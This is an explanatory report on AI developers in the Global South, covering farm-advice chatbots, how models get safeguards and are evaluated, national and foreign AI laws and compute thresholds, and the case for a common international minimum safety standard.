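# AI Developers in the Global South and the Case for Accessible International Safety Standards

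## Developers, safety rules and safety tests: the background

AI developers in the Global South are the companies, non-profit organisations, universities and public agencies in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and much of Asia that build, adapt or buy artificial intelligence systems. Many of them start from a model trained by a large company elsewhere and adapt it to a local task or language. The safety of the resulting system then depends on both that company's work and their own. Governments, companies and standards bodies, most of them in rich countries, have written laws, pledges, technical standards and tests for AI, mainly with the largest developers in mind.

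Digital Green, a non-profit that advises small farmers, runs a chatbot called FarmerChat that has handled more than 1.5 million queries in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, describe how the organisation adapted language models for farmers in Bihar, a state in eastern India. Off-the-shelf models tended to give generic advice about fertiliser, but a rice grower needs to know how many kilograms of urea to spread and how many days after transplanting. The models could also invent pesticide doses or planting times. So agricultural experts corrected the answers, and the team split them into single facts and trained the models further on those.

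FarmerChat is one of five farm-advice services in Kenya and Bihar that the Gates Foundation funded and GIZ, the German development agency, coordinated. The five services have reached more than 40,000 farmers, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, follow one question through such a service. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, calls and asks in Swahili when to plant. One model transcribes the speech and another translates it into English. A language model then writes a reply using a weather forecast and planting guidance from a stored library, and the farmer hears it in Swahili five to eight seconds after asking. An error at any stage can spoil the advice. In one Hindi case, the software turned "mushroom" into "mosquitoes" before the question reached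 the language model.

Wrong advice can do a farmer serious material harm, so it matters who checks it. Digital Green tested its own models. Eticas, which audits algorithms, assessed a farm-advice platform in the same two places, using a method set out in GIZ's *Responsible AI Assessments* (2024). Several organisations had supplied the platform's data, models and services. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the assessors had to ask which of these organisations was responsible for accuracy once the advice reached a farmer. GIZ's backing made the assessment possible, and the developers took part voluntarily.

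### What counts as the Global South

No authority keeps a list of Global South countries, so writers borrow a list of developing economies or choose their own definition. In its *Classifications*, UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, broadly defines developing economies as those in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea) and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). Galdon Clavell and Magaard use a narrower definition that covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. The narrower definition leaves out China, which makes a large difference to any count of AI developers.

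International organizations don't always agree on which economies are developing. UNCTAD's *Classifications Newsletter* (2025) places Singapore among the developing economies of South-eastern Asia, while the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) groups it with advanced economies such as Switzerland and Australia. The UN's grouping is partly political, because it treats whether a state counts as developed or developing as that state's own sovereign decision.

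Disagreement over which countries belong to the Global South changes published figures. When government testing bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), ten members signed the founding statement, including Kenya and Singapore. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count both as Southern members. At a February 2026 meeting, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, counted only Kenya, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Each count is correct under its own definition, so readers need the definition to judge how far the South takes part.

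Any such label also covers countries with very little in common. India can fund a national AI programme, for example, while a small island state may have nobody whose job is AI policy. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, attribute growing differences within the group to the concentration of infrastructure, capital and models elsewhere, and treat Pacific Island states and Caribbean nations as a separate type.

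### Who builds, and from what

A few teams train a model from scratch. Tanzania's government did so to set priorities for road repair, according to *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024). Existing algorithms had been trained on data from smooth American and European roads, but more than 95 percent of Tanzania's roads are partially paved dirt, so researchers labelled local road data by hand and trained a new model on it. In Brazil, the makers of Robot Laura built a system that uses recent vital signs to estimate whether a hospital patient will deteriorate. In Southeast Asia, developers trained the language model SEA-LION on data in eleven languages used in the region, including English and Chinese. Models built for a narrow prediction task, like the Tanzanian and Brazilian ones, can be fairly small. A leading general-purpose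 model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Training such a model further on local data is far cheaper than training a new one from scratch. Digital Green did this further training with Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters. It also adapted GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service, because OpenAI does not release that model's parameters. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) describes a comparable Indian chatbot, Krishi Sathi, which answers farmers in English and Hindi.

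Other teams train no models themselves and build on a company's hosted service, usually for a fee, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The Kenyan farm-advice bot on WhatsApp roughly fits this pattern. Opportunity International, a charity, leads the project. DigiFarm, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Safaricom, supplies local advice and access to farmers. The technology company Gooey.ai hosts the software that links the language model, the stored farming documents and WhatsApp. Such teams can rewrite the model's instructions and the documents but do not control the model itself.

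Finally, public agencies buy systems or have others build them. Authorities in the Indian state of Telangana run Samagra Vedika, which links a person's records across different databases. The city of Buenos Aires used facial recognition to look for fugitives. Such an agency may never see the training data, and its strongest means of influence is its contract with the supplier.

Policy documents often use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who adapts someone else's model or builds a product on it. The term covers both Digital Green and the makers of the Kenyan bot, although the two have very different powers to make a model safer or less safe.

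### How a model gets its safeguards

Bengio and colleagues divide the making of a general-purpose system into stages, and developers can add protection at nearly all of them:

1. They collect text, images or other data and filter out some of the harmful material.
2. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. The product is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in when to refuse.
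3. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers. They also reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. Most of a chatbot's habit of declining dangerous requests comes from this stage.
4. They build the model into a product and put other software around it. This can include a guard model, a classifier that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe so that the product can block it.
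5. After release, they watch how people use the system and correct faults.

A downstream developer does not receive all of this. A team that uses a model through an API normally keeps whatever filters and monitoring the provider runs on its servers. A team that downloads open weights gets the results of the first three stages but has to supply the other two itself.

Fine-tuning repeats part of the third stage with a smaller and more specialised set of data. Digital Green's data paired farmers' questions with verified facts, and the training rewarded the model for producing those facts. The team used a cheap method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

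W + (α/r)·BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only B and A. Digital Green set r at 8 and α at 16. For a table with 4,096 rows and as many columns, that means training 65,536 numbers in place of nearly 16.8 million, which is why an organisation with a modest budget can afford it. The correction nevertheless acts on every answer the model gives, including answers to questions that have nothing to do with farming.

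### How a safety evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a system does. The evaluator writes a set of prompts, runs them through the system and collects the answers. A person or another model (a model judge) then labels each answer against a written rule, and the evaluator reports a rate. If a chatbot gives harmful help on 30 of 200 dangerous prompts, its harmful-answer rate is 15 percent. How far the rate can be trusted depends on who wrote the prompts, in which language, and who decided what counts as harm.

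Safety can mean that a model refuses to help someone do damage or that it gives correct advice, and a system can succeed at one and fail at the other. Many well-known tests measure the first, but a farmer more immediately needs the correct dose, and Digital Green's tests mostly measure the second. The team compared each answer with the facts its experts had approved and measured recall (the share of approved facts that appeared in the answer) and precision (the share of the answer's facts that the experts had approved). Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini raised recall from 26.2 to 50.3 percent and lowered precision from 64.3 to 53.3 percent. Singh and colleagues accept this trade-off because they judge a missing precaution more dangerous than a slightly imprecise recommendation, though another team might reasonably disagree.

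Singh and colleagues also looked for answers that contradicted the experts, for instance on a dose. Across 200 pesticide questions, the unadapted models contradicted the experts in 3.2 percent of answers. The fine-tuned models, with a second model rewriting their output, did so in 1.4 percent. That is about six contradictions compared with three, so the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

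Using AI models to grade answers saves a great deal of labour, but the models have biases. Digital Green used GPT-4o to grade the style of answers, including some from versions of GPT-4o, and a model may favour writing like its own. As a check, four agronomists compared pairs of answers to 308 questions without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 203 times. However, each agronomist saw different questions, so the check could not measure how often they would have agreed with one another.

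Galdon Clavell and Magaard reserve the word "audit" for a structured, independent assessment of one particular system, in use or nearly so, that ends in documented findings. Digital Green's tests were thorough, but they do not meet this definition because Digital Green was assessing its own system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the lighter assessments Eticas carried out with GIZ do not meet it either.

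### The layers of a safety regime and what triggers them

A safety regime consists of four kinds of instrument. The first is law, which a regulator or court can enforce. Many government documents on AI are strategies or sets of principles that nobody can enforce. These make up 78 percent of responsible-AI frameworks in Global South countries, compared with 42 percent in the North, according to figures from the Global Index on Responsible AI published by African Wireless Comms (2026).

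At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of performance in many languages. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of it by law.

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, and an outside body can certify compliance with it. The best-known standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's management processes and paperwork, so a certified company could still run a chatbot that recommends the wrong pesticide. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a purchasing contract requires them.

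The remaining layer is testing bodies, mainly the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. They examine advanced models and develop ways to test them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the institutes have no mandate to examine systems already in use.

Whether a rule applies to a developer depends on what triggers the rule. The widest trigger is *place of sale*. The European Union's AI Act covers providers anywhere that put a system on the EU market, so a Nairobi company with a customer in Lisbon may fall under it while a competitor with only Kenyan customers does not. A *type of use* trigger applies duties to systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, whatever the size of the model. A *revenue* trigger limits duties to big companies. California's law on frontier models, for example, reserves its heaviest obligations for developers with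 more than $500 million in annual revenue.

*Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a rough measure of how capable the model is. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the EU's figure. Digital Green trained the model further on 9,572 examples, going through them three times. Assuming 500 tokens per example, this added about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one millionth of what Meta had used. A threshold like the EU's can cover developers of very large models but will hardly ever cover teams that adapt small ones.

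People who want to change this disagree about where to begin. Some want a common minimum standard, a short set of duties and tests that would apply in every country and that a small team could meet. Others, including the founders of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, whose launch Digital Watch recorded, want institutions in the South to design the tests and decide what counts as harm. A third group would put computing power, data and skills before new rules. They can cite the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), which criticises the present system for marginalising many developing countries' priorities. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would start by having funders and public buyers refuse to pay for any system that no independent assessor has examined.

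## Which countries and developers current rules leave out

The widest survey of national AI rules is the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), from the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa. It scored 135 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 100 on how far their governments protect people from AI's harms. A researcher in each country used public documents to answer up to 382 survey questions, and a second team checked the answers. Together they assessed 376 frameworks, ranging from statutes to strategies and guidelines, and 828 other government activities, such as training programmes and public registers.

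The survey covers 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025, so it misses several laws that governments have passed since. The Center included countries where it could recruit a suitable researcher, so they are not a random sample. The survey follows the United Nations' list of developing economies, which puts 98 of the 135 countries in the Global South, including China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

Each country's score combines AI policy (60 percent), the work of civil society organisations (10 percent) and what the Index calls enabling conditions (30 percent). These last are general features of a country, such as the rule of law, data protection and consumer protection, and their scores come from other organisations' datasets. Uganda received 5.62 for AI policy, 4.18 for civil society and 46.41 for enabling conditions, which gives

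0.6 × 5.62 + 0.1 × 4.18 + 0.3 × 46.41 = 17.7

Adams and colleagues then deduct 4 to 10 percent if there is credible evidence that the government has used AI in ways they class as an unacceptable risk, such as mass facial recognition. Uganda lost 4 percent and ended at 17.0. Nearly four-fifths of its points came from conditions that aren't specific to AI, so even this low score overstates the strength of its AI policy.

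The penalty is mild enough that China received the full 10 percent and still scored 43.6, ahead of India and Kenya. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a government responsible for serious violations can score fairly well. The Index measures what governments have written down and begun to do better than it measures how safe people are.

### Fewer rules, and fewer that bind

The average score is 27 in the Global South and 55 in the North. The gap in legal force is wider. In the South, 22 percent of framework cases are binding, compared with 58 percent in the North. A "case" is one of the Index's 17 policy topics in one country, so a single broad law can count many times, as with Peru's AI decree, which accounts for 13 cases.

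The average Southern country has frameworks on 4.7 of the 17 topics, and the average Northern country has them on 11.1. Multiplying these averages by the percentages above gives binding rules on about one topic for a typical Southern country and about six for a typical Northern country.

The South's coverage has grown by 83 percent since the first edition of the Index, compared with 35 percent in the North. But the South started from a much lower base and gained about two topics per country, while the North gained about three, so the gap widened. Much of the South's new material consists of strategies. More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

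The EU's AI Act accounts for much of the North's lead in new protections. Between the two editions, Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases in which a country gained an enforceable rule on a topic, 67 in the North and nine in the South. The Act, together with some other EU regulations, produced 51 of the 76 because it took effect in all 21 EU countries surveyed. Without those 51, the South's share of the gains would rise from 12 to 36 percent. That is still low for a group with nearly three-quarters of the countries, but it suggests that most Northern governments outside the EU have not passed many binding AI rules either.

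Frameworks also have to be implemented. The researchers found evidence of implementation in 45 percent of Southern cases and 66 percent of Northern ones, though even a workshop for officials could count. Of the 104 countries with at least one active framework, 70 had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had an independent oversight body and 23 had standards or certification schemes. The researchers relied on public evidence, so they may have missed work by governments that publish little.

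The reasons so much of the South's policy is non-binding are harder to establish. Adams and colleagues point to governments that want to attract investment and secure access to infrastructure that foreign technology companies dominate. Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues in a foreword that these governments lack bargaining power rather than legal skill. Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme puts more weight on shortages of money, infrastructure and people able to evaluate AI. The Index does not test these explanations against each other. Peru and Vietnam have both passed binding rules while depending heavily on foreign technology, so weak bargaining power cannot be the only explanation.

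### How far Southern countries differ

Country scores in the South vary widely around the averages. Brazil scored 63.3, just ahead of Spain and eleventh in the world, while South Sudan scored 4.0. Thirty-one of the 135 countries had no adopted AI framework of any kind. The table gives the Index's results by region, with the share of the 17 topics that binding and non-binding frameworks cover. Its regions do not match the North–South divide exactly. The Asia and Oceania region, for example, includes Japan and Australia.

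| Region | Countries | Average score | Lowest and highest | Topics under binding rules | Topics under non-binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 39 | 21.8 | 4.0 to 45.9 | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Caribbean | 8 | 22.4 | 9.0 to 47.9 | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| Middle East | 10 | 32.1 | 14.5 to 43.8 | 2.9% | 45.9% |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 33.0 | 6.0 to 56.4 | 8.2% | 32.4% |
| South and Central America | 14 | 38.9 | 15.6 to 63.3 | 14.7% | 29.0% |
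| Europe | 32 | 54.2 | 15.6 to 75.3 | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Northern America | 2 | 54.2 | 53.3 to 55.1 | 55.9% | 26.5% |

The Middle East and the Caribbean have similarly little binding law. But Middle Eastern governments have issued non-binding frameworks on nearly half the topics, so developers there have some guidance on what their governments want. Most Caribbean governments have issued nothing on most of the topics.

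Frameworks on the safety and security of AI systems were similarly spread. Eight of the 39 African countries had one, as did one of the eight Caribbean countries and eight of the 14 in South and Central America. No African country in the survey required the government to disclose the algorithmic systems it uses, and only four had a framework on how public bodies should buy AI. The lack of procurement rules matters to small developers as well as to citizens, because a public contract is often the first time anyone asks these developers for evidence that a product works.

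Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, have nearly opposite profiles. Nigeria scored 51.2 for AI policy and 41.8 for enabling conditions, while South Africa scored 10.8 and 62.7. South Africa has stronger general institutions, but its government had done much less about AI. Nigeria's total of 45.9 is slightly above New Zealand's. A published strategy earns points whether or not anyone can enforce it, so the higher total doesn't show that a chatbot user in Lagos has better legal protection than one in Auckland.

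### The law in nine countries

Of nine Global South countries often discussed in debates about AI governance, three have a dedicated AI law in force, two have bills before their legislatures, and four have relied mainly on strategies or guidelines.

**Peru** passed a short law promoting AI in 2023 and added detailed rules in September 2025 through Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM. The decree bans systems that use subliminal or deliberately misleading techniques to influence people's decisions. It classes AI used in employment, education and access to essential services as high-risk and requires a human rights impact assessment of such systems in advance. Adams and colleagues found no country in the Global South whose adopted rules covered more topics.

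**Vietnam** went further and passed a full statute. The National Assembly adopted it on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026 (government translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The law requires providers to assess each AI system and classify it as high, medium or low risk before deployment (VNA, *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*). Most systems already running have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until 1 September 2027 (Baker McKenzie, *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook*, 2026). They can keep operating in the meantime unless they pose serious risks (summary in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

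**Kazakhstan** signed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in November 2025 and brought it into force in January 2026. The law bans some uses, sorts systems by risk and requires labels on AI-generated content. Like Vietnam's law, it came too late for the Index, so the scores for Kazakhstan (32.3) and Vietnam (41.6) understate their current AI laws.

**Brazil** has a bill but no general AI law. The Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The Senate's version sorts systems by risk and gives people rights to an explanation and to human review of some automated decisions. In July 2026 the Chamber postponed its vote until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).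 The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Companies did have to follow strict rules from the electoral court for the 2026 campaign, but there were not yet enforceable rules for AI in hospitals.

**Chile** is at a similar stage. The lower house approved a bill that merges proposals from President Gabriel Boric's government and members of parliament (CADE, *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*). In June 2026 the bill was with the Senate's committee on future challenges, according to CNC's legislative tracker, *Movimientos Proyectos Semanas del 15 al 19 de Junio* (2026).

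Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had no dedicated AI statute when the Index closed in September 2025. Kenya and Nigeria had national strategies, with Kenya's covering 2025 to 2030, and South Africa had a policy framework from 2024. None of these documents creates duties that a customer could enforce against a developer, though all three countries have data protection laws.

**India** deliberately chose guidance, and its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 recommend applying existing laws and filling gaps as they appear, without a separate AI act for now. But the government has made some narrower rules binding. From February 2026, for example, online platforms must label AI-generated content.

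Sorting countries by whether they have an "AI law" leaves out some enforceable rights in other statutes. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The Kyrgyz Republic's Digital Code gives people the right to object to automated decisions and to appeal to a regulator or court. In Uruguay, digital platform workers can demand a written explanation when an algorithm suspends or dismisses them. For a worker or loan applicant, such a provision could be more useful than a long national strategy.

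The newer statutes borrow from Europe. Baker McKenzie notes that many terms in Vietnam's law resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but finds discrepancies and vague points that the government still has to clarify. A developer that complies with one law cannot assume it complies with the other. Cai and Guan list this kind of regulatory spillover as one cause of the growing differences between Southern countries.

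### Whom foreign laws reach

Foreign law can apply to a developer whose own country has no AI law. The EU's AI Act covers systems sold on the EU market and some others whose output is used there. If a company in Kampala uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Lisbon and sends back only the ranking, the Act can still apply, because the employer uses the ranking in the EU.

The Act takes effect in stages:

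- **2 February 2025:** bans on a few practices, such as social scoring.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's power to fine those providers, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.
- **2 December 2027:** duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring.
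- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the two later dates.

The Act separates the provider of a *model* from the provider of a *system* built on it, though someone who fine-tunes a model could in principle be both. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If a fine-tuner doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines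 substitute a third of 10²³ operations for models below the systemic-risk level, since 10²³ is roughly where they start to treat a model as general-purpose.

The two best-known American state laws set far higher thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. Both laws address catastrophic risks from the most powerful models and offer very little to someone harmed by a small model's bad answer.

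### A health chatbot in Uganda

Consider a small company in Kampala that downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes it on 150 million tokens of health information and sells the resulting chatbot to clinics in Uganda. The same estimate of training compute as before gives:

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
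- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (150 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The EU would treat the company as a model provider at a third of the original figure, or 2.4 × 10²³, which is about 33,000 times the company's compute. To reach that threshold, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. If it did not know how its model was trained and had to use the fallback figure, its compute would still be about 4,600 times too small. Low-rank adaptation would lower its compute further, because it skips part of the arithmetic for the weights that stay fixed.

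The original model was trained with far less compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the American thresholds are 139 times the amount it used. But a modest amount of training can change how a model behaves, including how it answers dangerous questions, so compute is a poor guide to how much a fine-tuner has changed a model.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to the company while it sells only in Uganda, because it has no customers in the EU and nobody there uses its output. California's and New York's laws do not apply either, because it has not trained a frontier model. Peru and Vietnam regulate AI by type of use, and their rules might well have covered a health chatbot, but the company does no business there. Uganda had no AI statute at the Index's cut-off. No AI-specific law therefore requires the company to test whether its chatbot gives correct doses, to keep a record of errors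 or to let anyone else examine it.

Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act of 2019 applies to the personal information the company collects and gives medical records special protection. The company might also face rules on medical devices if the chatbot diagnoses patients or recommends treatment, and consumer or negligence claims if the advice injures someone. These laws offer some protection but leave gaps. Data protection law governs how the company handles a patient's records but barely addresses whether the medical advice is right. Negligence law usually applies after an injury, and a patient would have to show that the chatbot caused it.

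The original model maker's duties help the company only a little. The EU normally requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to businesses that build on them. It waives this duty for models under a genuinely free and open licence, unless they pose systemic risk. The assumption is that openness makes up for the missing documentation, but a small team may not have the staff to work out from the weights alone what the documentation would have contained.

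Suppose the company also sells its chatbot to a clinic in Lisbon. Its fine-tuning is as small as before, so it still does not become a model provider. But it is now the provider of an AI *system* on the EU market, and no compute threshold exempts it from that role. It must tell users that they are talking to a machine. If the chatbot gives only general health information, the company may have few other duties under the AI Act. The EU's data protection regulation would also apply to the clinic patients' health information.

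The company's duties depend largely on what it says the product is for. If it markets the chatbot as a tool for diagnosis or choosing treatment, the software will probably count as a medical device under EU law. If the device rules also require an independent body to assess it, the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. From August 2028 the company would then have to manage risks systematically, document its data and testing, keep logs, arrange for human oversight and appoint a representative inside the EU. A single sale would take the company from having no AI-specific duties to having some of the most demanding in the world, with no change to the model or the chatbot's answers.

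The patients in Kampala might benefit from this, since a company that has tested its product for Lisbon could use the same product at home. But the AI Act does not require this, so the company could sell the certified version in Portugal and an older one in Uganda. Tests designed for Portuguese patients might also miss the faults that matter most to Ugandans.

The table applies the same reasoning to other kinds of developer. It covers only AI-specific law, so rules on data protection, consumer protection and medical devices may also apply in every row.

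| Builder | EU AI Act | California and New York frontier laws | AI law at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugandan company, small fine-tuned health chatbot, sold only in Uganda | No | No | None at September 2025 |
| The same company, also selling in the EU | Yes, as a system provider but not as a model provider | No | None at September 2025 |
| Kenyan team building on a hosted model, with only Kenyan users | No, though the model's own provider has duties if it sells in the EU | No, though the model's developer may be covered | Strategy only at September 2025 |
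| Vietnamese company adapting a small model for local customers | No | No | Yes: it must classify the system's risk before deployment |
| Peruvian agency using AI to decide access to an essential service | No | No | Yes: it needs a human rights impact assessment first |
| Company with revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells it worldwide | Yes, including the duties for systemic risk | Yes, in New York from January 2027 | Depends on the country |

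## The case for a common minimum standard

No AI-specific law obliged the Kampala company to test its health chatbot before selling it to Ugandan clinics. Supporters of a common minimum standard want a few duties to apply to such a company wherever it works. The standard would be low enough for a small team to meet, and any country could require more. It might require developers to test a product in their users' language before release and to report serious harm. Most of the governments that called for common rules in 2026 were less specific, and several had much larger developers in mind.

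### What governments proposed in 2026

At the United Nations General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects some of the speeches. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, wanted AI governed by "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged faster work on a UN convention, a treaty that would bind the states that ratified it.

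Finland and Norway published a joint appeal the same week, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three parts:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation".
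- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed the appeal at its launch. Seven of those countries, including Kenya and South Africa, are developing economies by UNCTAD's definition, but none is in Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia. Four days later the number of countries had reached 26, still without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The appeal concerns frontier models, the most capable ones, so it would not directly cover a small fine-tuned chatbot. It could still help the Kampala company if the maker of its original model had to test that model properly.

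Jahangir and Hendrix report that Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a single set of global principles and standards. In November the British prime minister's office named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact and said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Kenya belongs to the G20 only through the African Union, and Barbados has no seat, so neither could count on shaping the text directly.

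Later that month, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for "a common foundation for AI safety", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that could not otherwise put these into practice. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted member states to develop the framework within a year.

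Adams and colleagues, who compile the Global Index, want a broader minimum standard, with binding rules in several high-risk areas, including government use of AI, children's rights, labour and people's ability to obtain redress. It would cover a welfare agency's simple scoring system as well as a frontier model.

### Harm that crosses borders

The first argument for a floor concerns how easily models travel:

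1. A developer in one country can alter an open-weight model and publish the new version for people in other countries to use.
2. Some altered versions will be less safe than the original.
3. A government has little power over a developer who lives abroad and has no business in its territory.
4. Therefore no government can fully protect its people with its own rules, and each has an interest in what the others require.

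The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by researchers and companies mainly from China, makes much the same argument, though its statistics are less convincing than its logic. It cites a European count of 11,079 cyber incidents in a year, of which 322, or about 3 percent, struck more than one EU country. The count covers all cyberattacks, not only those involving AI. An attack on one country can start in another, but the figures do not show how often AI harm does so.

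A related worry is that countries and companies will compete by cutting safeguards. Guterres warned of "a race to the bottom on AI safety" in September, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). President Javier Milei gave grounds for this worry when he told the General Assembly that Argentina would offer AI companies tax incentives and limited liability, and would not regulate in advance. A government that fears losing investment to a more permissive neighbour has less reason to avoid regulating if both have accepted the same minimum.

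The argument is strongest for models that could help someone cause harm at a distance. It is much weaker for a local chatbot that gives a farmer in Bihar the wrong pesticide dose, because nobody outside Bihar is harmed. It also depends on very wide participation, since a person with no product to sell could publish an altered model from any country that stayed out. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. A minimum standard without the United States would not cover many of the companies whose models other people adapt.

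### Equal protection

For the farmer in Bihar, supporters need a moral argument:

1. People have an equal claim to protection from serious harm, wherever they live.
2. The protection they get from AI rules now depends heavily on where they live.
3. A common floor would raise the protection of those who have least.
4. Therefore governments should agree on one.

The gap between North and South in the Global Index is good evidence for the second premise. Governments are trying to make their rules interoperable, so that a product or test accepted in one country fits the rules of another. Adams and colleagues also argue that without a rights-based floor, this "risks serving markets before it protects people".

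Small countries have a further reason to want a common minimum standard. At Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados alone would struggle to get that term from a large AI company. If many countries adopted the same rule, Barbados would not have to negotiate for it.

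The third premise is the most doubtful. A minimum standard raises protection only if someone enforces it, and the Index found evidence of implementation in fewer than half of Southern cases. Equal protection also may not require identical limits. A clinic with no doctor might reasonably accept a chatbot that a hospital in Lisbon would reject, if the chatbot was better than no advice. Supporters can answer that some failures, such as recommending a dangerous dose for a child, are unacceptable in both places, and that a minimum standard should cover only those.

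### Selling in several countries

A small exporter has to learn a new set of rules in each market. Vietnam's AI law is similar to the EU's but not identical, so a company may need two risk assessments for one product. Much of the cost of compliance is the same however much the company sells.

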